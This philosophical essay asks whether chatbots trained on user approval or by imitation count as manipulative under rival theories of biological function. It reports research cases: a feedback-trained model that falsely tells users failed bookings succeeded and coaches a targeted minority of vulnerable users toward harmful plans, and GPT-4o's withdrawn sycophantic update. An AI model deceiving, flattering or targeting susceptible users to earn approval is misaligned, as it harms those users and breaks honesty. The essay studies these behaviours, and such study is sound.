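# Does history or present tendency make an AI model manipulative? Functions in copied and distilled models

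## Manipulation without intent, and two theories of function

Manipulation is a way of influencing what people believe, feel, want or do. Philosophers usually distinguish it from coercion, which works through threats or force, and from rational persuasion, which works by giving people reasons, but they have never agreed on a definition. The manipulators in their examples have mostly been humans. More recently, critics have accused chatbots of manipulation, as well as recommender systems, the programs that choose which post or video a person sees next. The charge is puzzling because a manipulator seems to want something from the victim, and few people think a recommender system wants anything.

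One way out of the puzzle is to appeal to functions. A thing's function is what it is for, as opposed to everything it happens to do. The heart's function is to pump blood, even though the heart has no intentions. Perhaps a program's behaviour can likewise have the function of influencing people, and perhaps manipulation needs no more purpose than that. But then it matters where functions come from, since on some theories a trait's function depends on its past, while on others it depends on what the trait tends to do now.

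Suppose two chatbots give the same replies to the same people. When a user says goodbye, both reply with a remark that makes the user feel guilty for leaving, and many users stay. One, the reaction-trained chatbot, was trained on users' reactions. Guilt-inducing remarks kept people talking, so the training made such remarks more frequent. The other, the imitator, was trained only to imitate human writing, which contains plenty of guilt-inducing goodbyes. Its training didn't use any users' reactions. Are both chatbots manipulative, or only the reaction-trained one?

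Each chatbot runs on a trained model, whose weights are the stored numbers that determine how it responds to inputs. Training sets these numbers by adjusting them repeatedly so that the model's outputs come closer to a set of examples or earn a higher score, called the reward. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data or a new reward. Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. A habit can therefore reach a model by several routes, and the resulting behaviour may look the same whichever route it took.

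Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe two ways a system can learn to manipulate people without its designers wanting it to. Developers often train systems to imitate human data, which contain manipulative behaviour. Developers also train systems to earn approval, clicks or watching time, and manipulation can be an effective way to earn them. For example, a recommender system that maximises engagement might steer users into a long video series, because people who have already spent hours on something tend to continue whether or not they enjoy it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that nobody can at present rule out such unintended manipulation, partly because researchers lack good measurements and partly because they have no agreed definition.

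### Does manipulation need an intention?

Most philosophers who write on manipulation think it requires intent. Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson, who wrote *Manipulative Machines* (2022), summarise this view in Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a short piece for general readers. On this view, a manipulator intends, consciously or unconsciously, to get the target to do something, and shows too little concern for the target as an agent.

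Marcia Baron and Kate Manne both tie manipulation to an intention or motive, but neither requires much self-awareness. On Baron's account, as Carroll and colleagues report it, manipulators need not be aware that they intend to manipulate, as long as they have an aim and are reckless about how they achieve it. Manne allows that people can manipulate from motives they would sincerely deny having. Robert Noggle is more specific about the intention, holding that the manipulator means to make the victim commit a mistake. According to Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories*, all such accounts are appealing because intentions distinguish purposeful influence from accidental influence. People constantly affect one another through their looks, moods and presence, and very little of that is manipulation.

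When a program influences people, the intention behind that influence might lie with the people who built it. Pepp and her co-authors test this idea with an invented case. An engineer at Instagram builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest users. It measures interest in videos by watching time and interest in advertisements by clicks. After some training, it ends up showing Americans of all political views extreme-right videos that urge insurrection, next to advertisements for guns. Some viewers sympathise, while others find the videos repulsive but cannot look away. The engineer foresaw none of this and only wanted to match people with things they already liked. Something seems to have manipulated the repelled viewers into watching, but the engineer was not trying to do so.

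The intention might instead belong to the program. Carroll and colleagues offer a definition of intent that involves no claim about minds. A system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They also cite a checklist by Henry Ashton, a co-author of the paper. It says that a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. To apply these definitions, researchers would need to know what the system predicts about the world and what it is maximising, and neither is readily accessible in a language model. Researchers also disagree about what it takes to understand a system as planning.

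Some philosophers therefore leave intentions out and define manipulation by what it does to the target. In 2014, Anne Barnhill defined it as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that the person falls short of the ideals for belief, desire or emotion, typically in ways that do not serve their interest. Allen Wood similarly describes manipulative influence as bypassing or subverting a person's rational decision-making. These definitions fit the Instagram algorithm well, because it shows viewers more of whatever keeps their gut reactions going and never gives them an occasion to consider whether they want to spend the evening that way.

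If manipulation doesn't require intent, many other things fit the definition as well. For example, a walker might mistake a streak of mud on the pavement for a crack, swerve to avoid it, and step into a puddle. The mud directly caused a false belief and influenced the walker against their own interest, but nobody would say that it manipulated them.

Restricting manipulation to people would rule out mud, but it would also rule out every algorithm, and it would not explain why some influence by people isn't manipulative. Pepp and her co-authors describe Daniel, who is three months sober and has recently left a relationship that revolved around heavy drinking. At dinner with friends, he notices a stranger who looks very much like his former partner and suddenly feels a strong desire to get drunk. The stranger has influenced Daniel's desires in a way that bypasses his reasoning, but has not manipulated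 him. So whether an influence is manipulative cannot depend only on what it does to its target, whether a person or a thing exerts it.

### The explanation condition

Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson keep the influence-based approach and add one requirement, the explanation condition. An influence is manipulation only if the behaviour or feature behind it occurs partly because it tends to influence people in the objectionable way, by bypassing their rational decision-making. Nobody has to have had that tendency in mind.

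The condition gives the right result in each case. The mud is on the pavement because it fell off a boot, and it would be there even if nobody mistook mud for cracks. The stranger's face has nothing to do with how Daniel was going to react to it. But the Instagram algorithm shows insurrectionist videos partly because they get people to watch more than they would rationally have chosen to. Ordinary human manipulation also meets the condition. If a prankster paints a false crack on the pavement to make people swerve, the crack is there because painted cracks tend to fool people and the prankster planned to use that. On this approach, a tendency can explain a behaviour through someone's intention or through training on users' reactions.

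The account gives a necessary condition for manipulation, not a full definition, so a behaviour could meet it without being manipulative. A fire alarm, for instance, is shrill because shrill noises jolt people before they think, but few would call it manipulative. The account also leaves open whether it describes the concept of manipulation people already have or improves on it. The Cardiff University piece describes revising and "fixing up" an intention-free concept, and gives a practical reason for doing so. If the algorithm itself can be the manipulator, the public can ask companies to take precautions without waiting for proof of what particular engineers intended.

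If the condition is a proposal, ordinary speakers' readiness to call the imitator manipulative does not refute it. A critic would have to show that the improved concept serves its purposes badly, for instance by excluding a chatbot that harms people just as the reaction-trained one does.

### Klenk's indifference view

Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, sets out a rival account, which he calls the indifference view. It defines manipulation as social influence that meets two conditions. First, the function of affecting other people explains the influence, so it is not accidental. Second, the aim of revealing reasons to those people does not explain the choice of means. Revealing reasons means showing people what supports the action, belief, desire or emotion in question. A manipulator chooses means that work and is indifferent to whether they reveal reasons.

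Klenk includes functions in his account so that it can cover influence that nobody intends. One of his examples is a website that makes it easy to subscribe and very hard to cancel, a design critics call the roach motel. Its function is to lock customers in, and that function explains the design. His other main example is the YouTube program that picks the next video. It optimises for a goal without checking whether an extremist video gives the viewer any reason to watch. Klenk does not deny that people at technology companies have had intentions. He mentions Sean Parker, a former president of Facebook, who said that its makers knew they were exploiting a weakness in human psychology. But he argues that even there, the link between such an intention and the influence on a particular user is tenuous, whereas we can still identify the function of the design.

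The indifference view and the explanation condition can conflict. Klenk borrows a case from the philosopher Moti Gorin in which a politician gives voters sound arguments only because she thinks they will win her the election. Her voters reason well, so she isn't manipulative on an account based on bypassed reasoning. Klenk still counts her as a manipulator, because she would drop the arguments if something else worked better. The same would hold for a chatbot that learned from users' reactions to keep people talking and happened to do so by giving them good reasons to stay.

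Intentions played a larger part in Klenk's earlier work. *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk 2021) argues against the common thesis that manipulation is always hidden and proposes carelessness as its mark instead. He later preferred the term "indifference", because "careless" suggests laziness and many manipulators take great pains. *Interpersonal Manipulation* locates the fault in violating a norm about the intention that ought to lie behind influence between persons. A program can hardly violate such a norm. The functional wording of 2024 removes that obstacle, but it makes the account depend on which theory of function is right.

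Klenk suggests checking for indifference by comparing the means actually used with the means that would have revealed reasons. A reply that showed the user a reason to stay might mention something still unsettled in the conversation. Both chatbots give the guilt-inducing reply instead, so the check does not separate them. If only one of them manipulates, the difference must be in whether the replies have the function of affecting users. Klenk lists as an open problem that his view might classify far too many generative AI systems as manipulative. A strict theory of function would limit that number.

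A user might still have a complaint against both chatbots. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) distinguishes manipulative behaviour from manipulated behaviour. He proposes that behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the relevant way. Othello kills Desdemona because Iago has deceived him, and if Iago had been a machine, Othello's beliefs would be just as tainted. One can therefore consistently hold that users of both chatbots are manipulated but only one chatbot is manipulative. The dispute over functions is about whether the chatbots are manipulative, not whether their users are manipulated.

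### Why the habit exists, and why this reply came now

The explanation condition refers to "why the behaviour occurs", which can mean either why the chatbot has the habit of answering goodbyes with appeals to guilt or why it produced a particular reply to a particular user. The tendency to influence people can be part of either explanation without being part of the other.

Some moths have wing spots that resemble eyes and startle birds. If the spots persist because they startled birds in the past, that effect explains why moths have them, even though no moth has ever predicted what a bird will do. A confidence trickster, by contrast, may invent a ruse that nobody has tried before. The ruse has no history of success, so it is explained by the trickster's prediction of how the victim will react.

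Models could resemble either. Training on users' reactions might give one chatbot a direct link from goodbyes to guilt-inducing remarks, so that it makes the remark without estimating its effect. This chatbot meets the condition at the level of the habit. Another might generate several possible replies, predict how the user would respond to each, and send the one most likely to keep the user there. Guilt's tendency to keep people from leaving then explains its present reply, so the condition holds at the level of the reply, even if no user's reaction ever trained the model. A model could also meet the condition at both levels, and the imitator, as described so far, might meet it at neither, depending on what happens inside it when it answers.

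Carroll and colleagues draw a related distinction between incentive and intent. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward in training. It may not act on that incentive if it had too little data or training. Intent, in their thin sense, concerns planning about effects. They suggest looking for it with a method from Zachary Kenton and colleagues, who define agents roughly as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. If a system adapts its behaviour to maintain its influence on a person, that is some evidence of planning. One could test the guilt-inducing chatbots by telling the model, without further training, that a certain user leaves at once when anyone tries to make them feel guilty. If the model switches to something more effective with that user, the predicted effect is probably shaping its replies.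 If its replies stay the same, it seems to induce guilt out of habit, regardless of the predicted effect.

Such a test gives no information about training history, and a record of the training would not settle what the model computes when it replies, so the two levels need separate evidence. They also bear differently on the dispute about functions, because a habit can persist, spread and have ancestors, whereas each reply occurs only once.

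### Etiological theories

Hearts pump blood, and they also make a throbbing noise. Garson uses this example in *Function and Teleology* to introduce the basic problem for any theory of function, which is how to distinguish a thing's function from its mere effects. On an etiological theory, a trait's function is the past effect that explains why the trait exists or persists. Hearts exist today because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive and reproduce, so pumping blood is their function. The noise is a mere effect because it doesn't explain why animals have hearts.

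This can look like an effect causing its own cause, backward in time. Garson resolves this puzzle with the example of zebra stripes, which seem to deter biting flies. Today's zebras have stripes because the stripes of earlier zebras deterred flies and natural selection preserved the trait, not because of the flies their own stripes will deter.

Larry Wright gave the idea its modern form in a 1973 article. Godfrey-Smith wrote in *Functions* (1993) that the article decisively reoriented the debate. For Wright, the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. The definition covers artifacts as well as organs. Windscreen wipers are on the car because they clear water from the glass, and the clearing results from their being there. If X is the guilt-inducing reply and Z is keeping users in the conversation, Wright's first clause becomes "the reply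 is there because it keeps users in the conversation". This is very nearly the explanation condition, which differs in accepting a partial explanation and in specifying a bad kind of influence. Pepp and her co-authors thus come close to saying that manipulative behaviour has manipulation as its function in Wright's sense.

Wright's formula proved too broad. Garson recounts a counterexample by Christopher Boorse in which a laboratory hose leaks a noxious chemical that knocks out every scientist who comes to mend it. The leak is there because it knocks out scientists, and knocking out scientists is a consequence of its being there, yet that is surely not the leak's function. Many philosophers concluded that a trait has a function only if it was selected over alternatives. The leak was never selected over other leaks, or over sound hoses, for knocking out scientists. Neander's *Functions as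 Selected Effects* (1991) defends a theory of this type, on which a trait's proper function is the effect for which natural selection selected it.

The word "for" in that definition distinguishes selection for an effect from the retention of a by-product. Selection favoured hearts for their pumping and retained the throbbing only because a pumping heart throbs. Similarly, a model's habit may become frequent in training because it earned reward or because it came along with another habit that did. An observer could not always tell which had happened from the model's outputs alone.

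Garson describes a weaker etiological theory, set out by David Buller, that doesn't require competition. It is enough that the trait contributed in the past to its bearers' fitness and thereby to its own reproduction. Suppose a gene variant that does nothing useful spreads by chance to everyone in a small population. Then the environment changes so that nobody could survive without it. There is no variation for selection to work on, so the variant has no function on the stronger theory. It does have one on Buller's, because later generations have the variant partly because of what it did.

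Ruth Millikan's theory is the most elaborate of the family and extends furthest beyond biology. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) gives a rough version with two conditions. An item A must meet one of them to have the proper function F, and meeting one is close to sufficient.

1. A originated as a reproduction of earlier items, for example as a copy or a copy of a copy. Those items actually performed F in the past, partly because they had the properties that A reproduces, and A exists because of those performances.
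2. A originated as the product of some earlier device that had F as a proper function in its circumstances, and that normally brings F about, in those circumstances, by producing an item like A.

An item that falls under the second part has a derived proper function, which comes from the function of the device that made it. For example, the mechanism that colours a chameleon's skin has the function of hiding the animal, which it does by producing patterns that match the background. If the chameleon sits on a carpet with a design that no chameleon has ever met, the resulting pattern has no ancestors that hid anything. The pattern still has the function of hiding the animal, because the mechanism that produced it has that function.

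The two parts correspond fairly well to the two levels of the explanation condition. The part about reproduction suits habits, which can persist and spread because of what they have done, and the part about products suits single replies. If a model has the proper function of keeping users in conversation, and normally does so by composing replies of a certain kind, then a reply of that kind has the function too, even if its wording is new. However, Millikan's derived functions do not require the model to predict anything, so a reply can have one without meeting the explanation condition through foresight.

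Millikan intends the definition to apply in the same sense to bodily organs, instincts, learned and reasoned behaviour, customs, words and artifacts. She offers it as a theoretical definition, like the chemist's statement that water is H2O, rather than an analysis of what people mean by "function". It should therefore be judged by how well it explains the many cases in which people find functions. Neander disagrees and defends conceptual analysis. The disagreement affects which objections count. Millikan can accept that her definition gives an odd result for an accidental duplicate such as Swampman, a man whom lightning assembles by chance from swamp matter, and deny that this is evidence against it. Defining functions by history also lets her say that a diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, because what a thing did in the past does not change when it breaks.

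### The propensity theory

In *Functions*, Bigelow and Pargetter (1987) object that etiological theories wrongly define a trait's function by its history. They compare function to biological fitness, which they take to be a disposition rather than a record of survival. Otherwise, "the fittest survive" would be an empty remark. Fitness is a disposition just as fragility is. A glass is fragile because of what would happen if it fell, even if it never leaves the shelf. Similarly, a character, their word for a trait, has a biological function just when it gives the creature a propensity, or standing tendency, that enhances its survival. On this view, a bee's sting has its function even though most bees never use it.

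They reach this definition by examining what a history of selection must contain. Sweating, for example, cools an animal down. For selection to favour it, sweating must have cooled animals when they were hot, and must have done so often enough to matter. A long run of flukes could in principle produce the same record of survival, but they argue that one would not then credit the trait with a function. So the trait gets its function from the standing tendency behind the record. That tendency existed before any record had built up, so the first animal that sweated already had a trait with the function of cooling it.

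The definition is relative to the creature's natural habitat, because the same trait can help in one place and kill in another. It can also apply at several levels, such as to a cell within an organ or an organ within an animal. Bigelow and Pargetter leave open how to define "enhances survival" in terms of probability. It could mean raising the chance of survival above some fixed threshold, or raising it significantly above what it would otherwise have been.

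Chatbots do not survive the way animals do, but Bigelow and Pargetter sketch an extension of their theory to artifacts. A structure has a function when its effects give it a propensity to be selected, even if it has not been selected before. People select artifacts for what they believe the artifacts do, and only their beliefs at the time of selection matter, so a blueprint from before the first prototype is not necessary. The habit of giving guilt-inducing replies therefore has the function of keeping users in conversation if it tends to get the model kept, copied or sold because users stay. Bigelow and Pargetter were not considering software, however, and applying their theory to a model requires deciding whose choices make up its normal surroundings.

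Bigelow and Pargetter say that the two kinds of theory agree about most traits of living things. They disagree about new traits that have not yet had time to be useful and old traits that are no longer useful. The two chatbots illustrate the first kind of disagreement. On both theories, the reaction-trained chatbot's guilt-inducing habit has a function, at least while it serves the company and its users respond as they did in training. If the imitator works in the same surroundings and gives the same replies, its habit has the same propensity, and so the same function on the propensity theory. On the etiological theory, the habit's function depends on which of its past effects explain why it is there. Users' reactions don't explain the imitator's habit, so any function it has must come from somewhere else, and the obvious candidates are the people who wrote the messages it imitates.

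Bigelow and Pargetter also think their theory explains more. They argue that if having a function means having contributed to survival, then a trait's function cannot explain why the trait survived. A present propensity can explain later survival, as fragility explains a later break. Their theory fits awkwardly with the explanation condition when that condition is applied to the habit. A new propensity to influence users can explain why a company keeps the model next year, but not how the habit got into the model. Anyone who claims that the condition holds from the first day must either find a history for the habit or show that the model's replies depend on predictions of their effect. Klenk's view leaves more room for the propensity theory because it refers to functions explicitly, and one could read "function" in the propensity theorist's sense.

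### Role functions

In 1975, Robert Cummins proposed a third notion, the role function, which is easy to confuse with propensity functions because it also concerns what things can do at present. Scientists often explain how a complex system does something by breaking the task down into simpler capacities of its parts. A part's role function is the capacity used in such an explanation. When a physiologist explains how the body circulates blood, for example, the heart's role function is its capacity to pump. Identifying a role function requires no reference to survival or ancestors, and as Garson notes, the choice of what to explain depends on the investigator's interests.

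The three notions of function treat the noise of the heart differently. For an etiological theorist, the noise has no function, because it was not selected for. Under Cummins's definition, it can have one in an explanation of how a clinic detects heart disease, because the doctor's stethoscope picks up the sound. Bigelow and Pargetter admit that their propensity theory, as first stated, also gives the noise a function, because it now helps people survive by alerting doctors. That sounds wrong, so they suggest a refinement to exclude effects that come automatically with something else, since a pumping heart would throb whether or not any doctor listened.

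Millikan finds role functions illuminating but denies that they capture purpose. A scientist can say that clouds function as producers of rain in the water cycle, but clouds are not for anything. She distinguishes what a thing functions as from what its function is. A rock can function as a paperweight, and a can opener that opens no cans still has the function of opening them. Cummins deliberately set aside purposes and designers' intentions.

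Role functions are easy to assign to the two chatbots. An accountant explaining how a company keeps its subscribers can cite the guilt-inducing replies of either one equally well. The explanation would be just as good if the habit came from a programming error that everyone regretted.

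## A model trained on its users' approval

The reaction-trained chatbot is the easy case because etiological and propensity theories agree that its habit has a function. Some real models closely resemble it. Researchers have trained models on the approval of simulated users, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered people too much.

### An experiment with simulated users

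Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a chatbot to win its users' approval and reported the results in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (November 2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already been through safety training. The users were simulated. In most settings, the same Llama model played the user and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10.

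The simulated users made four kinds of request. Some wanted encouragement to drink, gamble, steal or do something else harmful. Others asked for advice on whether to take a risky step, such as taking up smoking. A third group wanted to book a flight or a restaurant table, but the booking tool always failed and the user couldn't see the error message. The rest asked political questions that revealed their opinions.

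Training went in rounds. In each round, the model held a batch of conversations, and the researchers took the highest-rated one-sixteenth as good examples and the lowest-rated one-sixteenth as bad ones. They then adjusted the weights with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which makes replies like the good examples more likely and replies like the bad ones less likely. The adjusted model held the next batch.

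Within a few rounds of training, the model was telling users that failed bookings had gone through and agreeing with extreme political views. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a gambling habit, was thinking of selling medicine from her workplace to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her on how to hide it.

In these runs every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, especially for people seeking something like therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy setting with a mixed population. Most users now rated sensible advice highly, but a minority, whose background notes suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rated it highly when the model encouraged their harmful plans. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their plans while still giving the others sensible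 advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little change.

This was an early result with small models. The researchers found similar effects in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters, but did not test any model on real users. They cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues from about the same time, in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead the people who evaluated their answers.

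Simulated users also make it harder to say what function the habit acquired. During training, the model's encouragement raised the ratings given by a language model playing a person, but it never influenced a human being. Philosophers have a similar problem with frogs, which snap at any small dark thing that moves. The frog's history fits both the claim that snapping was selected for catching flies and the claim that it was selected for catching small dark things. An etiological theorist could likewise say that the encouragement's function is to influence users, or only to raise a simulator's ratings. The problem is less serious when real people supply the approval.

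### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Real people supplied some of the approval used to train GPT-4o, a model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the model's previous version on Monday.

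The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said that these ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that users sometimes prefer more agreeable replies. It also believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The company called this an early assessment. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from earlier the same week, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

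This account allows two explanations of the flattery. Perhaps users gave a thumbs-up to flattering replies and training made such replies more common. Or perhaps the model already tended to flatter for some other reason, and did so more once the main signal no longer suppressed it. In that case, training would not have selected for flattery. OpenAI thought that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, which supports the first explanation at least in part. The company could have tested the two explanations by retraining the model without the thumbs ratings, but it did not report doing so.

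Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI had tried the new model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because of the users' response. OpenAI was choosing between two whole models, the old and the new, partly by how people reacted to them, which is much closer to the usual idea of selection than adjusting one model's weights.

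### How approval spreads a habit

A made-up example shows how quickly approval can change a model's behaviour. Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question with either a flattering reply or an informative one. At first, 10% of its replies are flattering. Users approve 80% of the flattering replies and 60% of the informative ones. In each round of training, the developer multiplies the share of each kind of reply by its approval rate and rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

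The odds of flattery, meaning its share divided by the share of informative replies, start at 1 to 9. Each round multiplies them by 80/60, or 4/3. After eight rounds the odds are about 1.11 to 1, so flattery makes up about 53% of replies. If users had approved only 50% of the flattering replies, each round would have multiplied the odds by 5/6 and flattery would have nearly disappeared.

| Rounds of training | Share of flattery if users approve it 80% of the time | Share of flattery if users approve it 50% of the time |
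|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 13% | 8% |
| 4 | 26% | 5% |
| 8 | 53% | 2.5% |

Flattery becomes common in the example because users approve of it, even though nobody wants the model to flatter and the model doesn't need to predict what users will like. If users approve because flattery bypasses their judgement, the habit meets the explanation condition.

The change in flattery's share in a single round equals that share, times the share of informative replies, times the difference between the two approval rates, divided by the average approval rate. In the first round that is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 ÷ 0.62, or about 3 percentage points. If the model never flatters at the start, the formula gives a change of zero, so approval cannot make it begin.

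Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to earn a score that predicts people's preferences. In an idealised version of this training, the probability of each reply ends up proportional to its original probability times e^(βr). Here r is the reply's reward and β is the strength of the training. They show that the change in any behaviour is

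new average − old average = Cov(behaviour, e^(βr)) ÷ average of e^(βr),

where Cov is the covariance across the original model's replies. A behaviour therefore becomes more common exactly when it tends to occur in replies with a higher weight e^(βr). In the flattery example, the approval rate takes the place of that weight.

If we treat e^(βr) as fitness, this equation matches one that George Price derived for biological selection in 1970, except that his has an extra term for changes between parent and offspring. Price showed that selection changes a trait's average by the covariance between the trait and fitness, divided by average fitness.

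Real training is more complicated. Users' ratings are noisy, and developers usually train on a reward model, a second model that predicts the ratings and makes its own errors. Developers also combine several rewards, as OpenAI did. A change to the weights that makes one reply more likely also affects replies to other questions. Shapira and colleagues also note that under strong training, a few replies with extremely high rewards can outweigh the average and reverse the direction of change.

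They tested the prediction on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. They then had a model write several replies to each question and picked the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen reply agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher, and less often on the others.

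### Is training a kind of selection?

The shared equation applies to any process that reweights things, including a sieve that sorts gravel, so it doesn't settle whether training gives habits functions. Stricter etiological theories, such as Neander's, require selection among rivals. In evolution, the rivals are traits of organisms that leave different numbers of offspring. Gradient training, the usual method, works on a single set of weights, not a population of models that reproduce. It calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the score, then overwrites the old values with ones that improve it.

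The changes made in training are also directed. Mutations occur whether or not they would help the organism, and selection then preserves some of them, whereas a gradient indicates in advance which changes will help. On this view, training is more like a potter shaping a bowl than like natural selection. But a bowl gets its function from the potter's intentions, and nobody at OpenAI intended GPT-4o to flatter people.

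Training looks more like selection if one considers replies instead of weights. Williams and colleagues point out that their method finds better-rated behaviour only by random sampling. The model produced varied replies, the simulated users rated them, and the ratings determined which replies shaped the next version. The later adjustment of the weights was aimed at approval, but the variation in replies was not.

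In Garson's version of the etiological theory, a trait can get a function through differential retention, without reproduction. Differential retention means that some items in a population last longer than others because of what they do. His examples include connections between neurons, which survive or disappear depending on their activity. He also requires that members of the population affect one another's chances of lasting. Without that requirement, the hardness of rocks on a beach would have a function, since hard rocks outlast soft ones.

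Ways of replying to the same message arguably meet Garson's requirement. Their probabilities must add up to 100%, so flattery can become more common only if other replies become less common. But a critic can object that these are not separate items. When a room warms up from 18 to 20 degrees, the two temperatures have not competed. Similarly, a model with a 10% chance of flattering someone may have one complicated disposition that training modifies. Researchers could answer the critic by showing that the model has separate mechanisms for flattery and for giving information, and that training strengthened one at the expense of the other.

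In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) give training history a similar importance in a debate about meaning. They ask whether a language model's internal states can be about things in the world, or have meaning only because people interpret the model's output. They conclude that the states of some models, particularly those fine-tuned with human feedback, can be about the world because these models have the right causal and historical relations to it. They do not claim that the models understand anything. If a history of human feedback can give an internal state a meaning, it seems reasonable that it could also give a habit a function. But someone who denies that training can confer functions will probably reject their conclusion about meaning too.

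Etiological theorists also don't have to require competition. Winning approval helped flattery persist, which is enough to give flattery that function under Buller's weaker theory and Wright's formula. The explanation condition doesn't refer to selection either.

Millikan's derived proper functions offer another way to assign flattery a function. On this account, flattery's function derives from that of the training procedure that produced it. If the procedure's function is to produce replies that users approve of, flattery inherits that function, but if its function is to produce helpful replies, and approval only measures helpfulness, flattery is a defect. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models explicitly discourage flattery, which favours the second description. The claim that flattery has the function of winning approval is therefore better supported by the replies that earned approval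 in the past than by the purpose of the training procedure.

### Selection for an effect, and by-products

Even if training is a kind of selection, a habit may have become common without being selected for any effect of its own. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated this with a children's toy that sorts balls by size. Only the smallest balls, which all happen to be green, fall through to the bottom. The toy selects the green balls for their size, and their color plays no part.

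The same can happen in the flattery example. Suppose every flattering reply ends with an exclamation mark and no informative reply does. The share of replies with exclamation marks will then also rise from 10% to 53%, even if users don't care about them. Counting exclamation marks before and after training would not show whether users care. Testing which feature users approve of would require some flattering replies without exclamation marks and some informative replies with them. Another test would be to hide the exclamation marks from users and see whether they still become more common.

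Meta has done something like the second test. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company developed 15 versions of a chatbot that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, to increase users' engagement. In one experiment, the researchers removed all emojis from the replies before the reward model scored them, but the average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of training. They concluded that the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Since the reward model did not receive the emojis, training cannot have selected them for their effect on the score.

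Nie and colleagues also found that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is saying thank you or wishing them a good night. A reward model trained on these ratings may learn that flattery predicts approval, even if the users were approving of something else. If a developer then trained a chatbot on that reward model, the chatbot would flatter more because flattery raised the reward model's scores, not because it influenced users. Partly for this reason, Meta used predictions of users' reactions only to help choose training examples, and did not train the chatbot directly to maximise them.

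Flattery could also be a by-product of selection for appropriate agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) examined three datasets in which people had chosen between chatbot replies. The preferred reply was more often the more validating one than the less validating one, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, though ties were the most common result in all three. The preference for validation was often strongest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. A model trained on such choices might learn to agree in general, including with people who are wrong.

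However, people sometimes do reward bad agreement. When users made mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, validation had a 23.4-point advantage in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, but a 2.3-point disadvantage in Community Alignment, a dataset from paid or recruited annotators in five countries. So whether flattery is selected for its effect on people can depend on whose approval the developer uses.

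The best evidence that a harmful habit was not a by-product comes from the simulated therapy conversations. The model gave bad advice mainly to the users who rewarded it, whereas it would have given bad advice to everyone if the extra training had simply worn away its earlier safety training. In a follow-up, Williams and colleagues removed the hints about gullibility and made favourite colour, red or blue, the only difference between the two groups. Only users who liked red rewarded encouragement. The model learned to target them faster than it had learned to target gullible users. Liking red doesn't make bad advice more natural, so the ratings must explain the pattern.

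In another variation, both groups of users began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others. Its behaviour still followed the ratings, though less accurately, as one would expect if training had selected encouragement for its effect on the ratings.

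These results concern why the model has the habit, and do not show that it predicts a user's reaction each time it replies. Williams and colleagues looked for signs of such planning by letting the model write out its reasoning before it answered. The model usually justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and quite often expressed willingness to deceive users for their own good. But the researchers warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at a reply.

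### What counts as success for a model?

A propensity theorist needs to say what counts as success for a model, but doesn't need to settle whether training is selection. Success for an animal is survival, while success for a model could be earning a high reward, winning users' approval, or staying in service. A habit that helps with one of these may not help with the others.

Habits that earn a high reward score can fail to increase engagement, as Meta's twelfth version shows. A reward model based on user traffic preferred its replies in 70.7% of comparisons, well above the usual 50–65%. Yet when Nie and colleagues tested it on real users, their measure of how deeply people engaged fell by 2.9%. With GPT-4o, user approval was not enough to keep an update in service. Users in the small trial liked the update, but OpenAI withdrew it within days of releasing it to everyone.

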